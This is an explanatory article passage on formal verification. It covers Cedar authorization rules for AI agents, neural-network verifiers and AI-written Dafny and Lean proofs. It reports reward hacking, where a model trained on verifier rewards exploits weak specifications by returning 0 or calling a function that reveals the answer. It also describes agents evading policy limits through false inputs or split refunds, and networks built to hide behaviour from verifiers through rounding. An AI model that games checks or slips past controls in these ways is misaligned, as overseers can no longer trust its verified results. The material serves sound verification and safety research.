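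Testing links the production program to the model less strongly than a proof would, but it let Cedar's developers write the program in ordinary Rust and optimise it freely. Cutler and colleagues found the program 28 to 81 times faster than two other authorization systems on three example applications.

### Checking a policy for every request

A correct engine can still enforce a bad rule, so Cedar's developers also built a tool that analyses the rules. It translates the rules into formulas for an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but also handles numbers, text and sets. Cedar has no general loops, which keeps the formulas finite.

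Let a be the refund amount, d the order date and n the current date, with dates counted in days. The two refund rules allow a request when

allow(a, d, n) = (a < 500) ∧ ¬(d + 90 < n)

To find out whether the agent could ever refund $500 or more, one asks the solver for values that satisfy

allow(a, d, n) ∧ a ≥ 500

There are none, because a would have to be both below 500 and at least 500. This single answer covers every amount and every date.

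A second question gives a less comfortable answer. Nothing in the rules requires the amount to be positive, so

allow(a, d, n) ∧ a < 0

has solutions, such as a refund of −$50 on an order placed today. Depending on how the refund tool handles negative numbers, it might charge the customer $50. Adding `context.input.refundAmount > 0` to the `permit` rule closes the gap.

The solver can also compare two versions of a policy by looking for a request that only one of them allows. If the author corrects `< 500` to `<= 500`, the solver finds a refund of exactly $500 on a recent order, and the tool reports that the new version is more permissive. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a change whose effect is harder to spot. An engineer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three simpler ones, including a `forbid` rule for private photos. The comparison shows that owners can no longer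 see their own private photos.

In Cedar, two groups cannot contain each other, but a solver that isn't given this constraint might return a counterexample in which they do. Stating the constraint for all possible groups can prevent the solver from reaching an answer, so the translation includes it only for the groups and users that appear in the policies. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this is enough for the solver to find a difference between two policies exactly when one exists. AWS has since proved the translation correct in Lean. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

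This proof connects the formulas to Cedar's meaning as defined in Lean, but only testing connects that definition to the Rust engine. AWS therefore goes too far in saying that the proof ensures the results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". While the evaluator's `in` bug was present, a correct analysis could have given the wrong answer about the running program.

For AI agents, AWS runs some of these checks automatically when a customer attaches rules to a gateway. They catch, for instance, a `permit` rule that can never apply because it requires someone to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. They also help when a language model writes the rules from a description in English. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that returns errors from Cedar's validator and translator to the language model. The finished policy matched the intended one in 89% of 200 cases,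 compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 22 policies still allowed or denied something they shouldn't have.

### Harmful requests that the rules permit

The rules can check only what is in the request, and the language model supplies much of it. In the refund policy, `orderDate` is one of the tool's inputs. If the agent gives yesterday's date for a year-old order, the 90-day rule does not apply and Cedar allows the refund. A rule about the caller's identity is safer, because the identity comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The refund tool could also look up the order date itself.

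Even with accurate inputs, a permitted request may be harmful. If an attacker persuades the agent to refund $120 to someone who is owed nothing, Cedar cannot distinguish the request from a legitimate one. The gateway checks only calls that pass through it, so it offers no protection if the agent can reach the refund system another way.

Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so an agent that may not refund $500 at once can still make ten refunds of $450. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a mistake that people can make when writing these rules. Suppose transfers may total at most $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows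 all three, because none has completed when each is checked, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third.

Dogwood's limits apply within a session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller chooses the session's identifier and can reset the count by starting a new session. The extension also limits verification, because Cedar's solver analysis does not work on rules that refer to the past.

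The examples in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) suggest that policy authors will miss having the analysis. One rule is supposed to stop an agent from trading shares after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. As printed, it does the reverse and permits trades only when the adviser has not been in contact within the last 15 minutes.

The rules also don't work together as intended. Five of the seven are `permit` rules for trades, each meant to impose a separate condition. The article says that a request proceeds "if all policies permit", but in Cedar and Dogwood, one satisfied `permit` rule is enough. An agent that has looked up a share price in the last 30 seconds could exceed the $60,000 limit on trades, because the rule about fresh prices permits the trade by itself. If the same conditions were written as `forbid` rules, any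 one of them could block the trade.

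## Neural networks: the verified network and the one that runs

Nobody can read a neural network and work out what it will do, as they can with a Cedar rule, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights, so there is no human design to compare with the result. Engineers can still state a property that the trained network must have and use a solver to check whether it does.

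A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. One widely used function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The properties are declarative and usually have the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this inequality".

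### Advice for aircraft on a collision course

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and needed less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of a prototype of these networks.

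Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

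One of the properties covers two aircraft flying straight at each other:

| Input | Region |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Heading of the other aircraft relative to one's own | At least 3.10 radians (half a turn is about 3.14) |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | At least 960 feet per second |

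For every input in this region, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks meet this requirement, in just under eight hours altogether. They left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

Simulations could not establish this for every input in the region, no matter how many were run. The proof rules out an absurd answer in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the aircraft avoid each other. They are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with another one to establish collision avoidance.

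The solver also found faults. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was to turn weakly left, a network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. The solver found an input for which the network did neither, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the specification was open to revision, as with the Rules of the Air.

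### How a solver reaches a verdict

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks the property. Each ReLU node either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which case applies at every node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which the standard simplex algorithm can solve. But 300 nodes give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

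Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It starts by allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It keeps calculating tighter bounds on each node's value. If a node's input must be positive, for example, its ReLU can't output zero and needs no split. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often made splitting on the rest unnecessary. The general problem is still NP-complete, so every known method will be too slow for some networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on several of the checks.

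A faster method, bound propagation, calculates only the bounds. Take a small network with one input x and the output

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose the property is that the output stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so bound propagation puts the sum between 0 and 2 and can't prove the property. The property is nevertheless true, because the two ReLUs are never positive together. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, each half gives a sum between 0 and 1, which is enough for a proof.

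A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation without splitting is incomplete because it may fail to prove a true property. Researchers use both kinds of verifier to check robustness, which requires a network to give the same label to every input within some distance of the original, such as a slightly altered copy of a photograph.

### Rounding and the order of addition

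The proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the processor rounds after almost every operation. In double precision, the gap between neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁶ is 2, so the processor rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back down to 10¹⁶. As a result, the order of addition matters:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Suppose a robot's neural network receives a number x that is close to 1 when there is an obstacle ahead. The network's score for stopping is 10¹⁶ + x − 10¹⁶, its score for driving on is always 0.5, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Over the real numbers, the score for stopping is simply x, so a verifier can prove that the robot stops for every x between 0.9 and 1. But a processor that adds from left to right gets 0 for every x in this range, so the robot drives into the obstacle, while a processor that first cancels the two large numbers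 gets x, so the robot stops.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but smaller rounding errors occur in every network. The order of operations also varies between machines, and sometimes between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check a network's results within a tolerance, attributes this variation to parallel sums, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in scheduling. Forcing every machine to use the same order is possible but makes the network slower.

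The verifier also rounds its calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error regularly and recalculated when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct verdict.

### Images that refute a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could systematically exploit floating-point errors. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked the networks' robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier.

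The attack starts with an image for which the verifier has proved robustness and darkens it until the verifier can barely prove robustness. It then finds a second image, within the permitted distance of the darkened one, that the network labels correctly by a tiny margin, according to the verifier. It randomly changes this second image's pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by up to about 0.0000002 until rounding errors change the network's answer.

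They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of running the network's convolutions, the operations that scan an image for patterns. All five are available in the PyTorch library. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases:

| Method of calculation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
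| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. Many of the attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time, so the table doesn't show how many images were safe.

One response is to use an incomplete verifier, whose cautious bounds leave some room for error. CROWN, one such verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then assumed that the attacker could also design the network, and built one for which CROWN's proof was wrong under all five methods of calculation. To save time, verifiers often merge a layer whose ReLUs are always active with the next layer, but the merged weights give slightly different results from the original two layers.

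This second attack matters to anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it's safe. Verifying a slightly larger region than necessary doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can scale up the rounding errors.

### Networks that recognise the machine

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs. To show that the first doesn't imply the second, they built networks with a hidden behaviour that depends on the machine running them.

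Slides about the work from Continental (2026), a car-parts company, include two calculations that such a network can use. The first is

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision when the processor adds from left to right. A network can multiply the result by a large weight to turn the hidden behaviour on or off. If the verifier calculates in double precision and the product runs in single precision, the verifier may examine only the harmless behaviour.

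The second calculation detects the order of addition, and also shows why interval arithmetic, which VeriPhy uses for its monitors, isn't enough. All three rows add the same numbers in double precision:

| Order | Processor's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | Exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and every interval contains it, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But a verifier that uses the order in the last row gets an interval containing only one number. If the deployed network adds in either of the other orders, its output lies outside that interval.

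Every verifier that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested was vulnerable to these attacks, so a verifier's result for an untrusted network is worth little unless it covers the machine that will run the network. The attacks require control over the weights, so they don't show that ordinary networks often behave differently from what a verifier has proved.

The February 2026 slides present two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which account for different orders of addition. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot also look for a way to close the gap between a verifier's theory and its floating-point implementation.

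### Leaving room for rounding

A formally verified verifier can fail in the same way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) covers a fast check based on a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how quickly a network's output changes with its input. Suppose the constant is 5 and the winning label leads by 2.0. If the input moves by 0.3, the lead shrinks by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the label stays the same.

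An earlier, unverified program for this check could round the constant down to zero. For a toy network with extremely small weights, it reported that no change to the input could alter the label, although changing the input's sign does alter it. Tobler and colleagues' program uses exact fractions and obtains a constant of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

The exact fractions remove rounding from the verifier, but the network still rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for images that refute the verified program's certificates. For three normally trained networks, the search found such images only when the permitted change was at most about 0.000002, far smaller than the distances people normally use.

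In a milder version of the 10¹⁶ example, Murray then added a million to every node of the digit-recognition network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. The network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray found such counterexamples to 7.9% of the certificates.

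Murray's remedy is to subtract the largest possible rounding error from the lead. The new check certifies an image only if

lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε the permitted distance. E₁ limits how far rounding can shift the lead for the original image, and E₂ does the same for every other image within the distance. In the example above, 0.5 of the lead remains after the Lipschitz term. If rounding could shift the lead by 0.3 for each of the two images, the check would refuse the certificate. The error limits hold for any order of addition, and Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq.

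The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. Its cost depends on the task. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the check certifies, for networks running in single precision:

| Dataset | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
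| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The extra measurements come from running the network in double precision before deployment, which shows how large some of the rounding errors are. Even with these measurements, almost a quarter of the certified CIFAR-10 images lose their certification. The check takes a few milliseconds per image. ERAN was the only other public tool Murray found that allows for rounding in networks of this size. In its single-precision mode, it certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks Murray compared.

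The theory doesn't cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, or hardware that departs from standard rounding. The theory has machine-checked proofs, but the program that performs the check is unverified Python. The program therefore has its own model-code gap, although this gap is much smaller than the one it was written to close.

Other researchers have tried to verify something closer to the running code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) translates networks into C and applies program verifiers that follow floating-point rules. According to Murray, these networks have at most 170,000 weights and biases, and the program verifiers solve few of the test problems. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people run a network and prove things about it from a single definition in Lean. It can use graphics cards, but through an explicit interface to code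 outside Lean.

Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If every exact result must be a multiple of some step, and the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Different machines would then produce identical results. This requires networks that work with coarse numbers, and in 2020 there was relatively little research on training such networks to be robust.

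### From the network's numbers to the car's position

Even a correct verdict about a network covers only its numerical inputs and outputs. People usually want a guarantee about the whole program, such as that a car stays on the road. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the verdict to such a guarantee. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the field has concentrated on fast algorithms and neglected the languages it uses.

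Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The controller is a neural network that takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

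Without any change in wind or steering, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as it did in the last one. Its next position would then be twice its current position minus its previous one. Adding the controller's output and the change in wind, and replacing the positions with sensor readings, gives

next position = (c + 2x − y) − 2e + e′ + w

where e and e′ are the errors in the current and previous readings and w is the change in wind. The three error and wind terms add up to at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 metres. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the car is safe if the controller always satisfies

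−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

for readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The simple formula c = y − 2x would do this perfectly, so the car doesn't really need a neural network, but that makes it a good example.

Networks learn best when their inputs have a standard range, so the program converts each reading from metres with the formula (x + 4) / 8 before passing it to the network. This turns −3.25 into 0.09375 and 3.25 into 0.90625. An engineer who writes the property directly for a verifier has to use these converted values. If the engineer forgets to add the 4 and enters the range −0.40625 to 0.40625, the verifier would accept it and might well return a proof. But those inputs stand for positions between 7.25 and 0.75 metres to one side of the centre, so the proof would not cover a car in the middle of the road.

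### One specification for three tools

Daggitt and colleagues divide the guarantee into three statements:

- Any controller that satisfies the inequality in metres keeps the car on the road.
- Any network that satisfies the converted inequality, combined with the conversion, is such a controller.
- The trained network satisfies the converted inequality.

The statement about the road was proved in the proof assistant Agda, by induction over the time steps. A specialised solver can prove the statement about the trained network. Neither tool works well for the statement about the conversion, because network solvers can't handle arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant someone would have to write out a property that may involve tens of thousands of inputs.

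Their tool, also called Vehicle, lets the engineer write the inequality once, in metres, together with the conversion. It then translates this specification for three purposes.

For training, Vehicle turns the inequality into a loss function, which measures how badly the network violates it. If c + 2x − y is 1.45 for some pair of readings, the loss is roughly 0.2, and if it is 1.0, the loss is zero. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes a successful proof more likely but does not guarantee one.

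For verification, Vehicle produces queries for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The inequality can fail on either side, so there are two queries. Let a and b be the converted current and previous readings. Marabou looks for values between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which

c + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 or c + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

Someone who knows about cars would not understand these numbers, but the engineer never has to see them. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. If there is none, the network satisfies the original inequality.

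For the proof about the whole program, Vehicle exports the inequality to Agda as an established fact about the controller. Agda gets the verification result from Vehicle instead of containing the network itself, because proof assistants have so far handled networks of only a few hundred nodes, while specialised solvers have handled millions. Vehicle stores the result with a digital fingerprint of the network file, so if someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until they verify the new version. The group that modelled the Remote Agent had no such warning when the programmers added new code.

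Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification preserve the specification's meaning, but they have not proved this for the export to Agda. Proofs in Agda also have to assume that Marabou's result is correct, although the team is working on certificates that a proof assistant could check, like those that planners can produce when no plan exists.

The method works only where someone can state what the network should do. This is possible for a steering controller, but nobody has precisely defined what makes a picture show a pedestrian. Marabou also accepts only linear inequalities, and real roads and cars are much more complicated than the ones in this example.

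Vehicle also treats networks as if they calculated with real numbers, as does Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues call the treatment of rounding an open problem. In the car example, the permitted errors add up to exactly 3 metres, which leaves no margin for rounding errors. The engineer could require 1.24 instead of 1.25, which would allow for ordinary rounding errors but would not protect against a network built to exploit them. A runtime monitor like VeriPhy's would handle both cases, using y − 2x as its fallback.

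## Programs and proofs written by AI

Daggitt and colleagues specified what a steering controller had to do, used a training program to search for a suitable network, and had a solver check the result. A language model can search for an ordinary program in much the same way. In vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and writes a program along with a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the result.

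Having a language model write programs and proofs resembles declarative programming, with the model doing the search. The model often makes mistakes, but the checker rejects faulty proofs, much as a validator rejects faulty plans. The proof is about the program itself, so nobody has to keep a separate description of the program up to date.

### A sum and its proof

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example in Dafny. This adapted version adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

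```
method AddUp(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

A person supplies the first three lines. The `requires` line specifies what must be true of the method's input, and the `ensures` line, called a postcondition, specifies what must be true of its output. The language model writes the rest, including the two invariants for the proof. Dafny needs these invariants because the loop may run any number of times, and Dafny cannot check every pass separately. Instead, it checks that the invariants hold before the loop, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition once the loop ends.

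Before the loop, `k` and `total` are both 0, which fits the second invariant. Each pass raises `k` by one and adds the new value to the total, and

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

so the invariant still holds afterwards. When the loop ends, `k` equals `n`, and the invariant becomes the postcondition. Dafny passes these formulas to an SMT solver and accepts the method for every n from 0 upwards.

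If the model leaves out the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though it computes the right answer. The error message goes back to the model, which tries again.

### The 2025 benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) contains 12,504 specifications drawn from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. For most tasks, each of nine models had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

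| Language | Specifications | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The last column is the relevant one for someone using only one model. The percentages cover about 6,900 of the specifications, because the group left out those that failed its quality checks and reported a large set of weaker Lean specifications separately.

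Dafny's solver finds much of the proof once it has the right invariants, and its integers have no upper limit. Verus adds proofs to Rust programs, whose integers have a fixed size. With 32-bit integers, the sum above would exceed the largest value, 2,147,483,647, at n = 65,536. A Verus version therefore needs a limit on n and a proof that no step overflows. Verus is also newer than Dafny, so the models had been trained on less Verus code.

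In Lean, the model has to guide the proof step by step. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models were trained mostly on mathematical theorems rather than programs. A person writing a Lean proof can also see after every step what remains to be proved, but the models received this information only after each complete attempt.

On tasks from the same benchmark, Verina, the nine models together solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the differences.

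The benchmark's software also had to stop models from cheating. In Dafny and Verus, a programmer can assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The software rejected answers that used these shortcuts and didn't let models alter the specifications.

### Results in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reuses 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these tasks in 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the same procedure, with reasoning switched off. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, search Lean's mathematical library and continue for up to 50 calls, it solved 95.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how Yao used the model.

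The proofs cost about 15 cents per task for the first ten calls, which solved 60.3% of the tasks. This cost excludes the charge for rereading earlier parts of the conversation. Allowing 50 calls doubled the average amount of text, which suggests a cost of about 30 cents per task.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, in which a language model hands parts of a proof to copies of itself, sometimes more than 300. For each of the 189 Verina tasks, EasyProver proved either the required statement or its negation. It also produced computer-checked proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

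Because such benchmarks had become too easy, the group built a harder one. A language model attempted 2,356 programming puzzles in Rust, and an existing tool, Aeneas, translated its programs into Lean. The group kept the 2,045 programs that passed every stage, including a check, like the one Cedar's developers use, that compared the outputs of the Rust and Lean versions. Another language model then wrote statements about the translated programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of statements about special cases but only 31.0% of those that gave an explicit contract for the program. Translated Rust is harder to reason about than Lean written for that purpose, because each proof must account for overflow, array limits and loops that change data in place.

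Real software consists of many parts that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 code repositories based on real projects, including distributed systems and smart contracts. The repositories contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. One specification in a banking example states that a newly created account has a balance of zero. It involves three functions, which create an account, check whether an account exists and look up its balance, so changing any of them can break the proof.

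The agents had 90 minutes to write all the functions and proofs for a repository. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, passed 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Its failures were concentrated in certain repositories. An average repository has 63 specifications, so almost none would have been completed if failures were independent and evenly spread. In the unfinished repositories, the remaining specifications typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had not found. The completed repositories had libraries of helper theorems that many proofs used. Stronger models have appeared since, so an agent could probably complete more than 27 repositories now.

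### AI-written descriptions for a model checker

Language models can also write descriptions for a model checker to search. In *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a system in English and lists properties, each with its expected result. A language model first extracts the constants, variables and actions, then plans the description. A second step translates the plan into the input language of PAT, a model checker for concurrent systems. If a result differs from what the user expected, PAT's counterexample goes back to the language model, which can repair the description up to five times.

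In tests on 40 systems, PAT-Agent consistently did better than language models that wrote the descriptions directly. Both the planning and the repairs contributed. A user can also list a property that should fail, such as "the car never moves", to catch a description in which nothing happens.

The repairs can be misleading, though. Suppose the user wants a car that never drives with a door open, and PAT finds a run in which it does. The language model may then change the description so that the car can start only when all doors are closed. If engineers haven't built the car's software yet, this corrects their design. If the description represents an existing car, that car will still drive with a door open, and the repair has removed PAT's evidence of the fault. PAT-Agent makes it much easier to write a description, but someone still has to connect the description to a program.

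In FORGE, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a language model first writes a controller in Java, which companies already use, and other software then extracts formal models from the code. FORGE builds on model-driven engineering, an established practice in which engineers keep structured models of a system and use automatic translators to derive code and documents from them.

Three tools check the extracted models. Dafny checks individual transitions, FDR4 checks how the communicating processes behave together, and Isabelle checks invariants and the absence of deadlock. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction for the next version of the Java code, so developers don't have to read the formal models.

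Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The largest controller had 618 lines. All 15 FORGE runs ended with code that passed every check. None of 30 single attempts passed, nor did any run in which the language model received compiler errors but no verifier feedback.

FORGE extracts new models after every change to the code, so they cannot go out of date as the Remote Agent's model did. The guarantee depends on the extraction being faithful, and the extraction works only for a restricted form of Java. People also had to write the requirements, including 81 for the chemical detector. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a step towards certification for safety-critical use, which seems a fair description of work on three small controllers.

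### What a passed check can hide

A checker compares a program with its specification, so a weak specification lets a useless program pass. This Dafny method is supposed to sort a list:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the output to be in ascending order. An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the method. Stricter specifications exclude the empty list but may still allow other wrong answers. For the input [3, 1, 3], these outputs would pass:

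| Added requirement | Output that passes |
|---|---|
| None | [] |
| Same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Same set of values | [1, 3] |
| Same length and same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| Same values, each the same number of times | Only [1, 3, 3] |

In Dafny, the last requirement is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. Similarly, the plan that put a block on itself passed its checks because the domain's author had forgotten a condition.

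Weak specifications are a particular problem when the checker's result is also the training signal. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded a small language model for Dafny programs that passed verification. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, but inspection showed that some of this gain came from poor specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the area the program was meant to find, and the model called it. (The sum example also reveals its answer, since a program can return n(n + 1)/2 without a loop.) Tan then used another language model to filter out tasks with weak or revealing specifications, and rewards on the remaining tasks were much lower.

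Even a specification that fully describes the output usually leaves out speed. A method that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one meets the full sorting specification, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Breen and colleagues saw this in practice on 250 competition problems. Repeated feedback from Dafny raised the share of verified solutions from 11.6% to 56.4%. They then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran the competition's original tests. Only 32 of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed, and only 6 of the 52 to medium ones. All the failures came from exceeding time or memory limits, not from wrong answers. This was partly because the Python code that Dafny generates is slow.

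Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent replaced the original algorithm with a simpler one that was less efficient but easier to verify. The agents then proved all 250 specifications for the affected repositories, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original code.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail:

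- The checker rejects the proof.
- The checker accepts the proof, but nothing ties the proved statement to the specification.
- The proof is tied to the specification, but the specification does not express what the user wanted.

They measured the first two by rebuilding an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and then converts them to Python. Each program came from the model Claude Opus 4.7. They counted a postcondition as tied to the specification if it mentioned at least one function or predicate defined there:

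| Set of problems | Dafny accepts | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved other properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that they return the right answer. The example in the earlier system's prompt had no postcondition either. It contained expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting acceptance as a single number rather than the earlier system.

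A useful postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" fails the test in the last column if written out directly, while a named predicate that is always true passes. The figures show how rarely the proofs referred to an external specification, but do not show that 98% of them were worthless.

For the third kind of failure, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, which rejects any program without such a reference. The system writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Rust. Of the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. As an example of how this can happen, they describe a method for finding the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result is not negative, so the method may return 0 for [5, 3, 7]. Some of the measured failures may have had other causes,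 such as an error in the conversion to Rust.

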